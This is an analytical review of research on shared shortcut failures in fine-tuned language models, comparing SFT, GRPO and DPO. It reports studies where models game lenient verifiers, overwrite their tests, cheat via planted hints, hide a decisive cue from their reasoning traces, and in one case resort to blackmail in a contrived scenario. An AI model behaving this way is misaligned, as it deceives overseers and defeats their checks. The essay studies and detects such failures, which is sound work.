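A shortcut predicts a particular wrong answer, so the tester should check which wrong answers the models chose. This check adds no information on a two-class task, because two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer. On four-option questions, two models that picked wrong options at random would agree on a third of the questions they both missed.

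When two language models both answer a question wrongly, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions on the HELM leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% expected from random choices.

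A tempting wrong option could explain much of this agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, so few questions can have been impossible. The questions probably included wrong options that reflect common misunderstandings of the law.

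The expected rate of agreement should therefore come from other models' answers to the same questions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this with 38 models. For each pair, they calculated how often the other 36 models gave the same answer as one another when wrong, and called the average $\bar h$. They then counted how often both models in the pair gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. The expected value is

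$$\bar h \times \frac{p_1 p_2}{1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' error rates. The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one of them is. In the running example, both rates are 0.3. If $\bar h$ is 0.6, the expected value is about 0.11. If the models gave the same wrong answer on 45 of the 50 questions they both missed, the observed value is $45/70 \approx 0.64$, because at least one of them was wrong on 70 questions.

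This baseline accounts for tempting options, but not for some questions being harder than others, because it uses each model's overall error rate. If the 50 questions that both models missed were hard ones, and the models agreed on only 30 of them, as other models would, the observed value would still be 0.43. The tester can more simply look only at those 50 questions. Agreement on 45 of them is 90%, which can be compared directly with the 60% expected from other models.

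The tester can then separate a position cue from a tempting option by moving the options. Suppose both models chose A, which was $3. If the tester moves $3 to C and both models still choose A, they are following the position. If they both switch to C, they are following the value. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, 60% of the errors came from models that gave highly consistent answers. Where the test reordered the options, the model repeated the same wrong content, so a preference for a position can't explain those errors.

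### Comparison with the base model and controls

Two models fine-tuned from the same base model should share many errors, even if they were trained differently. Kim and colleagues found higher agreement between models with the same architecture or from the same company. One pair of related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same pattern using a different measure. If SFT and GRPO both make a model more accurate, the remaining errors may overlap more just because both versions now get the easy items right.

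The best comparison is with the balanced controls for both methods. Suppose the balanced SFT and GRPO models both miss 30 of the 50 items that the confounded models both miss. The confounded models would probably have missed those 30 even without the confound, so it likely explains at most the other 20. If both confounded models give the answer the cue predicts on nearly all of those 20, and the controls don't, the tester has good evidence that the training data caused those failures.

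Testing the base model is useful but can miss an inherited tendency. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one of their measures, two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, showed almost no bias (0.04 and −0.03). After each had its own fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. Further experiments suggested that the base model still largely determined the direction of the bias. To find such a tendency, researchers have to fine-tune different base models on the same data.

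### An experiment that separates the causes

The experiment on the always-A questions would cross four factors: training method (SFT or GRPO), training data (confounded or balanced), base model (two unrelated models), and starting point (the base model, a checkpoint trained by SFT on balanced data, or one trained by SFT on confounded data). That makes 24 combinations, or 72 runs with three seeds each. The runs that continue SFT from an SFT checkpoint would show whether GRPO adds anything beyond longer training.

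The table shows what share of answers to shuffled questions would be A if each cause acted alone. The figures are hypothetical and cover one base model.

| Model | Confounded data | Base model's tendency | SFT stage | Ability or faulty test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25% | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| SFT on balanced data | 25% | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| SFT on confounded data | 95% | 60% | 95% | 25% |
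| GRPO on balanced data, from the base model | 25% | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| GRPO on confounded data, from the base model | 95% | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| GRPO on confounded data, from the confounded SFT checkpoint | 95% | 60% | 95% | 25% |

If the confounded data can teach the shortcut through either method, a model trained with GRPO should learn it even without an SFT stage. If a GRPO-trained model chooses A only after confounded SFT, it learned the shortcut from the data during SFT, and GRPO did not remove it. Someone who tested only the models in the third and last rows would see 95% in both cases and could not tell them apart.

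If the base model causes the preference for A, balanced training doesn't help, but a second base model trained on the same data should not show the preference. In the last column, accuracy is low in every row and the wrong answers show no preference for A. To distinguish a hard task from a faulty test, researchers could check the items by hand and give the models easier versions.

Real results will probably mix these patterns. If confounded data raise the share of A answers by 70 points in one base model and by 5 points in the other, both the data and some property of the base model matter. The larger Qwen2.5 models in Mishra and colleagues' experiment, which mostly resisted the position cue, may be an example. If SFT and GRPO start from the same checkpoint, use the same data and differ by 40 points across several seeds, the method matters too. If every confounded run ends near 95%, the methods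 may still differ with a weaker cue, because a perfect cue can bring both close to 100%.

Mishra and colleagues' comparison of confounded and balanced data covers only the GRPO half of this design.

### Swapping the data between base models

Itzhak and colleagues varied two of the factors independently, the pretrained model and the instruction data. They fine-tuned OLMo and T5 on each other's instruction data as well as their own, with three seeds per combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question shifts the answer. Biases caused by the instruction data should be similar in models trained on the same data, while those caused by pretraining should be similar in models with the same base.

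The base model was the better predictor. The researchers grouped the models by base model and then by instruction data, and calculated the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups and about 0 for groups that overlap. The score was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data, and 0.014 for random grouping. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared data sets.

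Even 0.104 is a low score, so the models with the same base were far from identical. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, and the experiment can't separate those differences from the effect of the pretraining text. More importantly, the instruction data contained no planted cue for these biases. The result shows that ordinary instruction data may leave a base model's tendencies largely in place, but not that strongly confounded data would do the same, and the always-A experiment suggests otherwise.

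### What supervised fine-tuning contributed to Gemini

A team at Google DeepMind tested which training stage gives Gemini its safety-related behaviour. They applied SFT, using Gemini's own data, to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. They then compared these models with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers and cheating on a programming task. The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly, which surprised the researchers. They warn that other model families, or future versions of Gemini, may not show the same pattern.

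This is evidence for the third cause in the table. If the SFT-only model already cheats as often as the production model, reinforcement learning isn't needed to explain the cheating. But every model in the comparison had gone through both pretraining and SFT, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also didn't include a model trained by reinforcement learning without SFT, and such a model might have learned to cheat too. The experiment compared overall rates, so the two versions may have cheated on different problems.

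In a follow-up, the Google DeepMind team separated the effect of the prompts in the SFT data from that of the responses. They examined three behaviours that Gemini 3 Flash showed after SFT and Olmo 3 did not: doubting that the year was 2026, using blackmail in a contrived scenario, and expressing distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong. They fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data and varied only which model had written the responses.

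With responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the doubts about the date and the blackmail persisted. With the responses from Olmo's data, which other models had written, they did not. Distress fell when the prompts changed, whoever had written the responses. It also depended on the base model, because Olmo showed much less of it than Gemini did after training on the same data. So one model's failures can have different sources, and "the data" can mean the prompts or the responses. (The blackmail comparison with Olmo is weak, since the researchers think Olmo may not have been capable enough to attempt it.)

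These results also complicate the claim that SFT is responsible. If the model that wrote the SFT responses was trained with reinforcement learning, SFT may only pass on what that model learned. Two models trained by different methods could then share a failure because they learned from the same teacher model.

The team also found that deleting suspicious data can be a poor test of whether the data caused a behaviour. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, the Gemini or Olmo response mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to those prompts with Olmo's largely removed the doubts about the date, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. A researcher who had tried only deletion would have wrongly concluded that those responses didn't cause the doubts. The balanced always-A controls avoid this problem because they keep the questions and change the position of the correct answer.

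### The same internal components, different results

Another way to look for a common cause is to compare what happens inside the models. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied what models do when a prompt contradicts a memorised fact. They trained nine versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, five with GRPO, three with SFT and one with DPO. For each of 1,089 facts that the starting model had memorised, they gave every version a false statement about the fact and checked whether its answer matched the statement or the memorised fact. Counting only answers that matched one of the two, the starting model followed the prompt 55.8% of the time.

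Gupta and Gupta also looked for the attention heads responsible, which are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They disabled the model's 336 heads one at a time and identified the eight that most affected whether it answered from the prompt or from memory. They repeated the search separately in the trained versions. The table shows average gains over four seeds.

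| Training | Gain in following the prompt | Top eight heads shared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reward for correct answers | 0.6 points | 8 |
| GRPO, same reward, prompt stressing evidence | 1.7 points | 8 |
| SFT, mixed data | 4.7 points | 7 |
| SFT, mostly conflicting facts | 6.3 points | 7 |
| DPO, conflicting facts | 9.2 points | 7 |

A similar search on a memory task found none of the same eight heads, so the overlap doesn't just reflect heads that matter for everything. The researchers also calculated the average difference between the starting model's internal activations when it followed the prompt and when it followed its memory. Subtracting this difference from the DPO model's activations lowered the share of answers that followed the prompt to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% when they subtracted a random change of the same size. For the SFT model trained mostly on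 conflicting facts, the shares were 26.7% and 67.2%. The drops probably overstate the effect, because these strong interventions damaged the models' output and more of the DPO model's answers then followed neither the prompt nor memory.

The results suggest that training mostly changed how the models used components they already had. They also show that two models can rely on the same heads and behave differently, since GRPO and DPO had very different effects on this task. Finding the same heads in an SFT model and a GRPO model therefore doesn't explain why both fail. The heads carry out the behaviour, but its cause may lie in the training data.

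The small gains under GRPO look like a failure inherited from the starting model. The model kept answering from memory because training did little to discourage this. In four of the five GRPO versions, the reward did not directly favour answers based on the prompt over answers from memory. On 61% of the training questions, the sampled answers also all received the same reward, so every advantage was zero. A short round of SFT beforehand hardly changed that share, and GRPO then added only 0.1 points.

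These results don't show that GRPO is worse than DPO at teaching models to use a prompt, because the two methods used different data and different amounts of training. DPO trained directly on conflicting facts, while most of the GRPO versions trained on ordinary questions. The starting model had also already gone through instruction tuning, so the heads may have acquired their role then rather than in pretraining.

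### Inherited components without inherited failures

Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, reports a case where a model inherited components from an earlier model but not its failures. He compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a related model trained further for cybersecurity, at deciding whether a script is malicious. Both models relied on the same early attention head and on heads in the same later layer, though the later heads differed in importance.

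Foundation-Sec scored 100% on 74 pairs of ordinary scripts, and Llama scored 95.3%. But when Fetterman tested both on 153 malicious scripts that he had rewritten without changing what they did, Foundation-Sec missed 19 and Llama missed none. Fetterman concludes that the security training taught Foundation-Sec to rely on particular words that usually accompany malicious code. On this evidence, it would be wrong to attribute the failures to Llama just because Foundation-Sec uses similar components.

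Llama's perfect score may also reflect a tendency to classify scripts as malicious. Its lower accuracy on ordinary scripts came from harmless scripts that it classified as malicious, and its scores leaned more strongly towards "malicious" overall. A model with that tendency will miss fewer malicious scripts even if it is no better at distinguishing them from harmless ones. Testing it on rewritten harmless scripts would show how much this tendency matters. The 19 misses also came from a few kinds of rewriting, with only four to six examples each, so they are better evidence of specific weaknesses than of an overall failure rate.

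The comparison also doesn't identify which part of the training was responsible. Foundation-Sec had both further pretraining on security text and instruction tuning, and it was built from the original Llama 3.1 model, not the Instruct version in the comparison. A matched control would be a copy trained in the same way on data where the suspicious words appear equally often in harmless and malicious scripts.

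### Does the same cue win under every method?

Confounded data don't determine which rule a model will learn. Suppose every positive review in a training set is in French and every negative one is in English. A model can score 100% by recognising either the sentiment or the language. A tester can find out which one it learned by trying it on negative reviews in French and positive reviews in English.

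On these reviews, the average log-odds that the model gives to the answer indicated by language measure how strongly it favours language over the other feature. Researchers could repeat this with many pairs of features and give each feature a strength, much as chess ratings summarise the results of many games. The difference between two features' strengths would then predict which one a model learns when the two are confounded.

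If SFT, DPO and GRPO all produced the same ranking of cues, models trained by any of them would be likely to rely on the same strong cue. If the ranking depended on the method, two methods could fail together on one data set and differ on the next. A shared failure on one confounded data set therefore can't show that the method is irrelevant. Cues probably differ widely in their effects, since search-like cues had a much stronger effect than code-like ones in *Spurious Tool Use*. A fair test would run each method on several cues, including some that are only slightly easier to learn than the intended rule, because differences between the methods are most likely to appear there.

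## Can reasoning traces and internal measurements confirm a shortcut?

Many fine-tuned models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Researchers who have a model's weights can also measure its internal activations. Either might help distinguish a model that solves a problem from one that picks option A and then writes plausible arithmetic. But a trace can justify an answer that the model reached another way, and a measurement can detect information that the model never uses.

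### Does the model settle on an answer too early?

A model that follows a cue doesn't need its working, so it should be able to answer before it has done much of it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built a test called TRACE on this idea. They cut a trace off at several points, force the model to answer from what is left, and average the reward over a few sampled answers. If $R(t)$ is the average reward after the first fraction $t$ of the trace, the score is the area under the curve:

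$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 R(t)\,dt$$

A model that can earn the reward only in the last tenth of its reasoning scores about 0.1, while one that can earn it from the start scores about 1. Trace length can't replace this score, because it changed in much the same way in models that cheated and models that didn't.

This formula uses the flawed reward from training, so the test also catches wrong answers that earn reward. In one experiment, the verifier accepted any negative number. The trained models wrote ordinary-looking reasoning and then put a minus sign in front of the result. A second language model that read the traces flagged few problems, but when the trained models were forced to answer early, their answers were already negative.

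Zhang and colleagues measure premature answer commitment without using a reward. After each step of the working, they force an answer and record how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

$$C = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the answer begins with token $i$. $C$ is zero when the model is certain of the first token and becomes more negative as the model becomes less sure. For example, $C$ is about −2.30 when ten digits are equally likely, and about −0.08 when one digit has a probability of 99% and the others share the rest. The trace's score is the area under this curve. Because the method needs no sampling, it took about 0.35 seconds per mathematics question, compared with 3.8 seconds for TRACE. One weakness is that the first token may be only the first digit of a long number or the start of a piece of code.

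They tested it in three settings. Two used GRPO, one with an index number that gives away the answer and the other with a lenient verifier, both described earlier. The third needed no training because the prompt gave the correct answer as a Stanford professor's opinion. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. F1 combines the share of flagged traces that are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that the method flags, and its maximum is 1.

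| Task and source of the shortcut | GPT-4o reads the trace | TRACE | Answer commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, professor's hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics, answer as index number | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, lenient verifier | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, professor's hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, solution placed in the prompt | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
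| Code, lenient verifier | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

Early commitment is a good indicator of the shortcuts that models learned in mathematics training. It is a weaker indicator on code and a poor one for the professor's hint. If half the traces were shortcuts, a method that flagged every trace would score 0.67, so most of the scores in those two rows may reflect very little detection.

Zhang and colleagues also chose the thresholds for both early-answer methods using labelled examples, which a tester looking for an unknown shortcut won't have. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using the average score of the model before reinforcement learning as the threshold. On mathematics, their method's F1 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was close to 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a language model reading the traces. On code, their method's F1 was about 0.6, compared with less than 0.1 for the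 language model reading the traces.

Wang and colleagues mostly used RLOO, a reinforcement learning method related to GRPO, and saw the same rise in scores when they switched to GRPO. Neither paper used SFT to teach a model a shortcut, so it isn't known whether models trained with SFT also commit early.

### What early commitment leaves open

These results depend on how the researchers decided which traces were shortcuts. When the source was a hint, Zhang and colleagues labelled a trace a shortcut if the answer was right with the hint and wrong in a second run without it. Chance alone can produce this label. If a model ignores the hint and solves a question 70% of the time, it will be right in the first run and wrong in the second $0.7 \times 0.3 = 21\%$ of the time. The method also labels a trace "faithful" when the model copies the hint on a question it could have solved without it.

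Wang and colleagues ran a stricter test by replacing the hint with a wrong one. It would be even better to count only the cases where the model gives the wrong number from the hint, since a model that ignores the hint will rarely give that number by chance.

The shortcut questions are also harder than the others, because a question is labelled a shortcut only if the model fails it without help. This may explain why, when Zhang and colleagues asked the model to judge whether its partial working would lead to a correct answer, it usually reported less confidence on shortcut traces than on faithful ones. Its working on the harder questions was probably worse, which would justify the lower confidence. Zhang and colleagues instead interpret the result as the model hiding its confidence.

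Early commitment shows that a model didn't need its reasoning trace, but not what it used instead. A memorised answer or an easy question would produce the same curve as a cue. Wang and colleagues warn that models rely less on their traces when they can guess from a short list of options, as they can with the always-A questions. To use the method there, a tester would have to compare the always-A model with its balanced control, and would still need to shuffle the options to identify the cue.

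Wang and colleagues tried to identify an unknown cue. They sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished the groups, and it found the index-number hint. Groups based on a language model's reading of the traces didn't reveal the hint, so the TRACE scores did produce better groups. But the prompt asking for the difference already stated that cheating cases "typically have hints at the beginning of questions/prompts", so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find a cue nobody has described.

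### Do models state the cues they have learned?

A model can learn to rely on a cue without giving it as a reason in its reasoning traces. In a preliminary experiment, researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on loan applications where the correct decision was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. (Nationality was the only rule that fitted the labels, so it wasn't strictly a shortcut, but the experiment still tests whether a model reports a cue it has learned.) The trained model followed nationality on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. Nationality appeared in 43.9% of its traces, hardly more than the 42.8% before training, and was never given as a reason. For two applicants who differed only in nationality, the model described the same small shortfall in income as minor for the Canadian and as a serious risk for the American.

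The researchers then took 1,200 traces that didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt and had the model decide again using the same trace. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so the decision mostly followed the trace, even though the trace left out the nationality that had shaped it. The traces often ended with a judgment of whether the applicant was likely to repay, which the model only had to turn into "approve" or "reject". When the researchers kept just the first half of each trace and let the model continue, only about 37% of the decisions stayed the same.

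A trace can therefore support or even determine the answer without revealing the cue. Changing one word in the application exposes the rule far more easily than reading many traces.

Models may be more likely to mention a cue in their reasoning traces when using it requires calculation. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced a hint such as "12" with a sum such as "3×3+3" that the model had to calculate. The model took longer to learn the shortcut, but it then had to write out the calculation, and a 72-billion-parameter model reading the traces could detect the shortcut. Using an option's position or a single word as a cue takes no calculation, so a trace that doesn't mention such a cue is very weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

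Some traces reveal a shortcut without mentioning it. One of Zhang and colleagues' models, trained with answers as index numbers, was asked without the hint how many of 93 students took only mathematics, given that 70 took mathematics and 54 took a language. It correctly calculated 39, but then cited "typical problem constraints and options", although the question had no options, and answered 28. The model could still reason here but discarded its correct result, much as some of the always-A models did.

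### Does the working produce the answer?

A tester can require the model to report more of its solution and check that too, instead of reading its reasoning. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, used two problems for which this is easy. In activity scheduling, the model sees a list of start and finish times and must choose the largest set of activities that don't overlap. In the other problem, it must find a list's longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest series of rising values in their original order, with gaps allowed. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, that is 335, 452, 606, so the length is 3. The model had to give both the number of items and the items themselves, and Alam and Rastogi made sure that each problem had only one correct set of items.

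They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, at first rewarding only a correct number. They then sampled 256 responses to each test problem and scored the most common one. In scheduling, accuracy on the number rose from about 24% to 68%, and accuracy on the exact sequence rose from 0.4% to 34%. The model had learned some scheduling, but about half as much as its accuracy on the number alone suggested.

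On the subsequence problem, the same reward improved accuracy on the subsequence's length, but the sequences themselves stayed poor. After a few updates, the model also stopped showing its work. The correct length is a small whole number that probably depends on obvious features such as the size of the list, so a model can often guess it. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the exact sequence instead, accuracy on the sequence rose from about 8% to 42%, while accuracy on the length rose only from 58% to 63%, so testing the length alone would have missed most of the improvement.

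To find the rule behind the guesses, Alam and Rastogi also used a statistical model to predict the language model's answers from simple features of each list, such as its range and the length of its longest rising run. The features explained none of the variation in the answers before training and 74% after training on the number alone. Alam and Rastogi take this as a sign that RLVR strengthened superficial heuristics. But a perfect solver's answers would be predictable too, because some of the features came from patience sorting, an algorithm that finds the correct length. The models rewarded for the sequence were better at finding it, and the features explained even more of the variation in their answers, at 78% and 84%.

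The scheduling traces were a clearer warning sign. The standard method is to sort the activities by finish time and then repeatedly take the next one that fits. The trained models' traces usually began with a supposedly sorted list. After training on exact sequences, the most common schedule was right on 72% of problems, but only about 2% of the sorted lists were completely correct. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the sorting doesn't reliably determine the schedule. That is probably right, although a list with two unimportant activities in the wrong order can still lead to the right schedule. Alam and Rastogi could have tested their conclusion by changing the order of the list in the trace and letting the model continue.

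When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only correct sorting, the model gave the sorted list as its final answer, and its accuracy on the schedules fell to almost zero.

### Can a probe show that a model uses a cue?

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. It learns a weight for each activation and uses the weighted sum to predict some property of the input, such as whether a review is positive. If it predicts well on new examples, the activations contain that information in a form that is easy to extract.

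Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained two probes at every layer, one for the correct class and one for the cue. Correlation-Dependent Representational Entanglement (CDRE) measures how closely their weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ line up:

$$\text{CDRE} = \left|\frac{w_c \cdot w_s}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert w_s\rVert}\right|$$

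The measure is 0 when the two directions are at right angles and 1 when they lie on the same line. Singh hypothesizes that a cue does the most harm when its direction lines up with the class's direction in the later layers.

Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B with supervised training on three cues. The first was capitalization, with negative film reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The second was a speaker label, with positive reviews beginning with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third was the share of words that two sentences have in common, which is a natural cue for entailment in the MNLI data. The table shows results when 99% of the training examples fitted the cue. The gap is the accuracy on a test set that fits the cue minus the accuracy on one where the cue is absent or uninformative. The last column shows results when training included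 a penalty that pushes the two directions apart.

| Cue | Model | Gap | Gap with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 30.2 points | 20.3 points |
| Capitals | Gemma | 37.4 points | 27.3 points |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 14.0 points | 14.2 points |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 11.5 points | 11.6 points |
| Shared words | Llama | 15.0 points | 4.8 points |
| Shared words | Gemma | 13.0 points | 2.6 points |

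For capitals, the final CDRE was 0.28 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma. For the speaker prefix, it was below 0.01 in both models, although the probes could detect the prefix almost perfectly. Singh concludes that a cue can be present in a model without doing much harm, and that CDRE shows when it becomes harmful.

The first half of this is certainly possible, but the speaker prefix is a poor example of it. Its gaps are almost as large as those for shared words, which Singh counts as a harmful shortcut. In separate runs that varied the strength of the cue, Llama's gap at 99% was about 30 points for the prefix and 15 for shared words. A tester who trusted a CDRE near zero would have missed a shortcut with a gap of more than ten points.

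The benefit of the penalty also needs replication. In all four cases where it worked, it raised accuracy on the test set without the helpful cue by exactly 10.0 points, which would be a surprising coincidence. The main results come from one random seed, and the variation in the plots for other seeds is labelled "illustrative" in their headings. For the film reviews, Singh fitted the probes on only 100 examples, and each layer has more than a thousand activations. Many directions would therefore separate the classes about equally well.

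### From decoding a cue to showing that it matters

A more basic limitation of CDRE is that it compares two probes but doesn't measure how the rest of the model uses the activations. Suppose a model stores the sentiment of a review as one number, $y$, and the speaker prefix as another, $c$, each either +1 or −1. The two probes read different numbers, so CDRE is 0. If later layers compute $y + 2c$ and answer "positive" when the result is above zero, the prefix determines every answer.

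The opposite can happen too. Suppose the first number is $y + c$ and the second is $c$. To recover the sentiment, a probe has to subtract the second number from the first, and CDRE is about 0.71. But if later layers do the same subtraction, the prefix has no effect on the answer.

To find out whether the cue affects the model's answers, a tester should first swap it in the text, giving positive reviews the "Speaker 2:" prefix and negative ones "Speaker 1:". If the model's answers follow the prefix and a matched control's don't, the model has learned the shortcut. Singh's test reviews had either the usual prefix or none, so the prefix never conflicted with the sentiment.

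Showing that the particular feature found by the probe is responsible takes a change inside the model. The tester runs the same review with each prefix and records the activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ at one layer. Then, in the first run, the tester replaces only the part that lies along the cue's direction:

$$h' = h_1 + \left(\hat{w} \cdot h_2 - \hat{w} \cdot h_1\right)\hat{w}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the cue probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. If the answer moves towards the class that goes with the second prefix, and a change of the same size in a random direction has little effect, then altering that feature can change the answer. Gupta and Gupta's experiment on prompts and memorised facts included such a random control. Singh's paper reports no such intervention.

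Changing the model's internal values can mislead if the text isn't also changed as a check. In the second example above, replacing $c$ with $-c$ in only the second number makes the subtraction give $y + 2c$, so the answer now depends on the prefix. The model would never produce that combination of numbers from real text, and changing the prefix in the prompt would not change its answer. An internal change that has no effect isn't conclusive either, since the model may store the same cue in several places.

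## Does passing the tests after retraining mean the shortcut is gone?

When a model always chooses A, trainers can retrain it on questions whose correct answers are spread evenly across the positions. If the model then passes a test with shuffled options, it may have lost the shortcut. It may instead have suppressed the shortcut, avoiding it on questions like those in the retraining data but still using it on others. Or it may have replaced the shortcut with another that this test doesn't detect, such as choosing the longest option because that option was usually correct in the new data.

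| State of the old shortcut | Original test | New domain | After further harmless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Passes | Does as well as a matched control | Still passes |
| Suppressed on tested inputs | Passes | May choose A again | May choose A again |
| Replaced by another | Passes | Fails where the new cue points to a wrong answer | Probably keeps the new shortcut |

The original test gives the same result in every row, so it can't distinguish these states. Some of the always-A models fit the middle row because they looked repaired on arithmetic but still chose A on most questions from other subjects.

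### Recovery after corrupted fine-tuning

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* that GRPO can undo the damage from very bad SFT data. They worked with OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, and GSM8K word problems. They made the bad data with a program that inserted an error into a correct worked solution and carried it through the later steps. In a problem about the size of a class, for example, multiplying by 2 instead of dividing gave 72 students instead of 18.

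The researchers used six kinds of error, placed each in the first or last equation, and corrupted between 10% and 100% of the examples. They also varied whether the working, the final answer or both were wrong. Including one uncorrupted baseline, this produced 361 SFT models. They then trained each model with GRPO on the original, correct problems.

After SFT alone, accuracy was 43.6% with correct solutions and averaged 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. A question counted as correct if either of two sampled answers was right. After GRPO, the average was about 60% at every level of corruption, close to the 60.7% reached from correct solutions. No model trained on corrupted solutions finished more than 1.83 points below the one trained on correct solutions, although the worst had scored almost zero before GRPO. GRPO without SFT reached 35.0%, while GRPO after SFT on eight short sums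 with wrong answers reached 69.3%. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly taught the model the form of a solution and GRPO taught it to reason.

For this model and these errors, that is good evidence that final accuracy on GSM8K depends little on whether the SFT solutions are correct, but much weaker evidence that GRPO made the model unlearn anything. The researchers measured only accuracy on GSM8K test questions, the same kind of problem GRPO had just trained on, and didn't test another domain or train the models further. A model that had only suppressed what it learned from the incorrect solutions would also have recovered its accuracy on those questions.

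The errors were not shortcuts either, because no cue in the question predicted them. The condition with wrong working and a correct final answer comes closest to a shortcut. A model could learn from such examples that its answer need not follow from its working. Rewarding only the final answer would do little to remove that habit, and testers would have to check the working to detect it.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a habit that SFT introduced, if the verifier rewards it. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which models could overwrite the tests that scored them. After SFT on reasoning traces, only 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating, two of six models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models learned to cheat without that SFT, so these counts don't show that the SFT made cheating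 more common. However, the real performance of those two models levelled off rather than collapsing.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) sorts earlier findings into two views, one that RLVR only inherits reward hacking from the base model and one that RLVR amplifies it. Much probably depends on the reward. Misra and colleagues' experiment gave no reward for wrong answers, whereas the other experiment rewarded cheating.

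### Does a suppressed habit come back?

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested how well a repair survives later training. They first taught GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to cheat, using SFT on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In 80% of these, the prompt contained a hint naming a wrong option, such as a claim that an MIT researcher had given the answer as E, and the target answer followed the hint. (The targets were wrong, so this was a planted habit and not strictly a shortcut learned from confounded data.)

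The researchers then tried to remove the habit with 1,000 new questions that also had misleading hints. SFT trained the model on correct solutions. GRPO rewarded the correct option and penalised the hinted one. A third method, gradient-ascent unlearning, directly lowered the probability of the cheating answers while still training on normal ones.

The researchers' method, PEARL, extends GRPO. Once a model has mostly stopped cheating, nearly all its sampled answers are good, so it gets no practice at recovering from a bad start. PEARL therefore saves answers from the cheating model, cuts them off at random points and has the model continue them. A saved answer might break off after "I just noticed the hint says the answer should be (E)", and the model earns the reward only if it reaches the correct option. PEARL scores only the continuation and compares it with others from the same starting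 text.

The exploit rate is how often a model switches to the hinted option when a hint appears, counting only questions it answers correctly without the hint. The table gives averages over three seeds for GPT-OSS-20B, whose exploit rate rose from 26.1% to 70.3% after it learned to cheat.

| Repair | Straight afterwards | After 6,000 harmless examples | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
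|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

Training on the harmless examples, which were mathematics and programming problems with worked solutions, roughly doubled the exploit rate after every repair. This would happen if the repairs had suppressed the shortcut without removing it. However, all the rates stayed well below the original 26.1%, so the extra training may just have moved the models part of the way back towards their original reliance on hints. A useful control would be a model that had the same repair training without ever learning to cheat.

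The differences right after the repair are also based on few questions. The test has 200 questions, and at a clean accuracy of about 57%, only about 114 of them count toward these rates, so 5.9% is about seven questions and 2.0% is about two. The gap after 2,000 cheating examples is much larger and more convincing.

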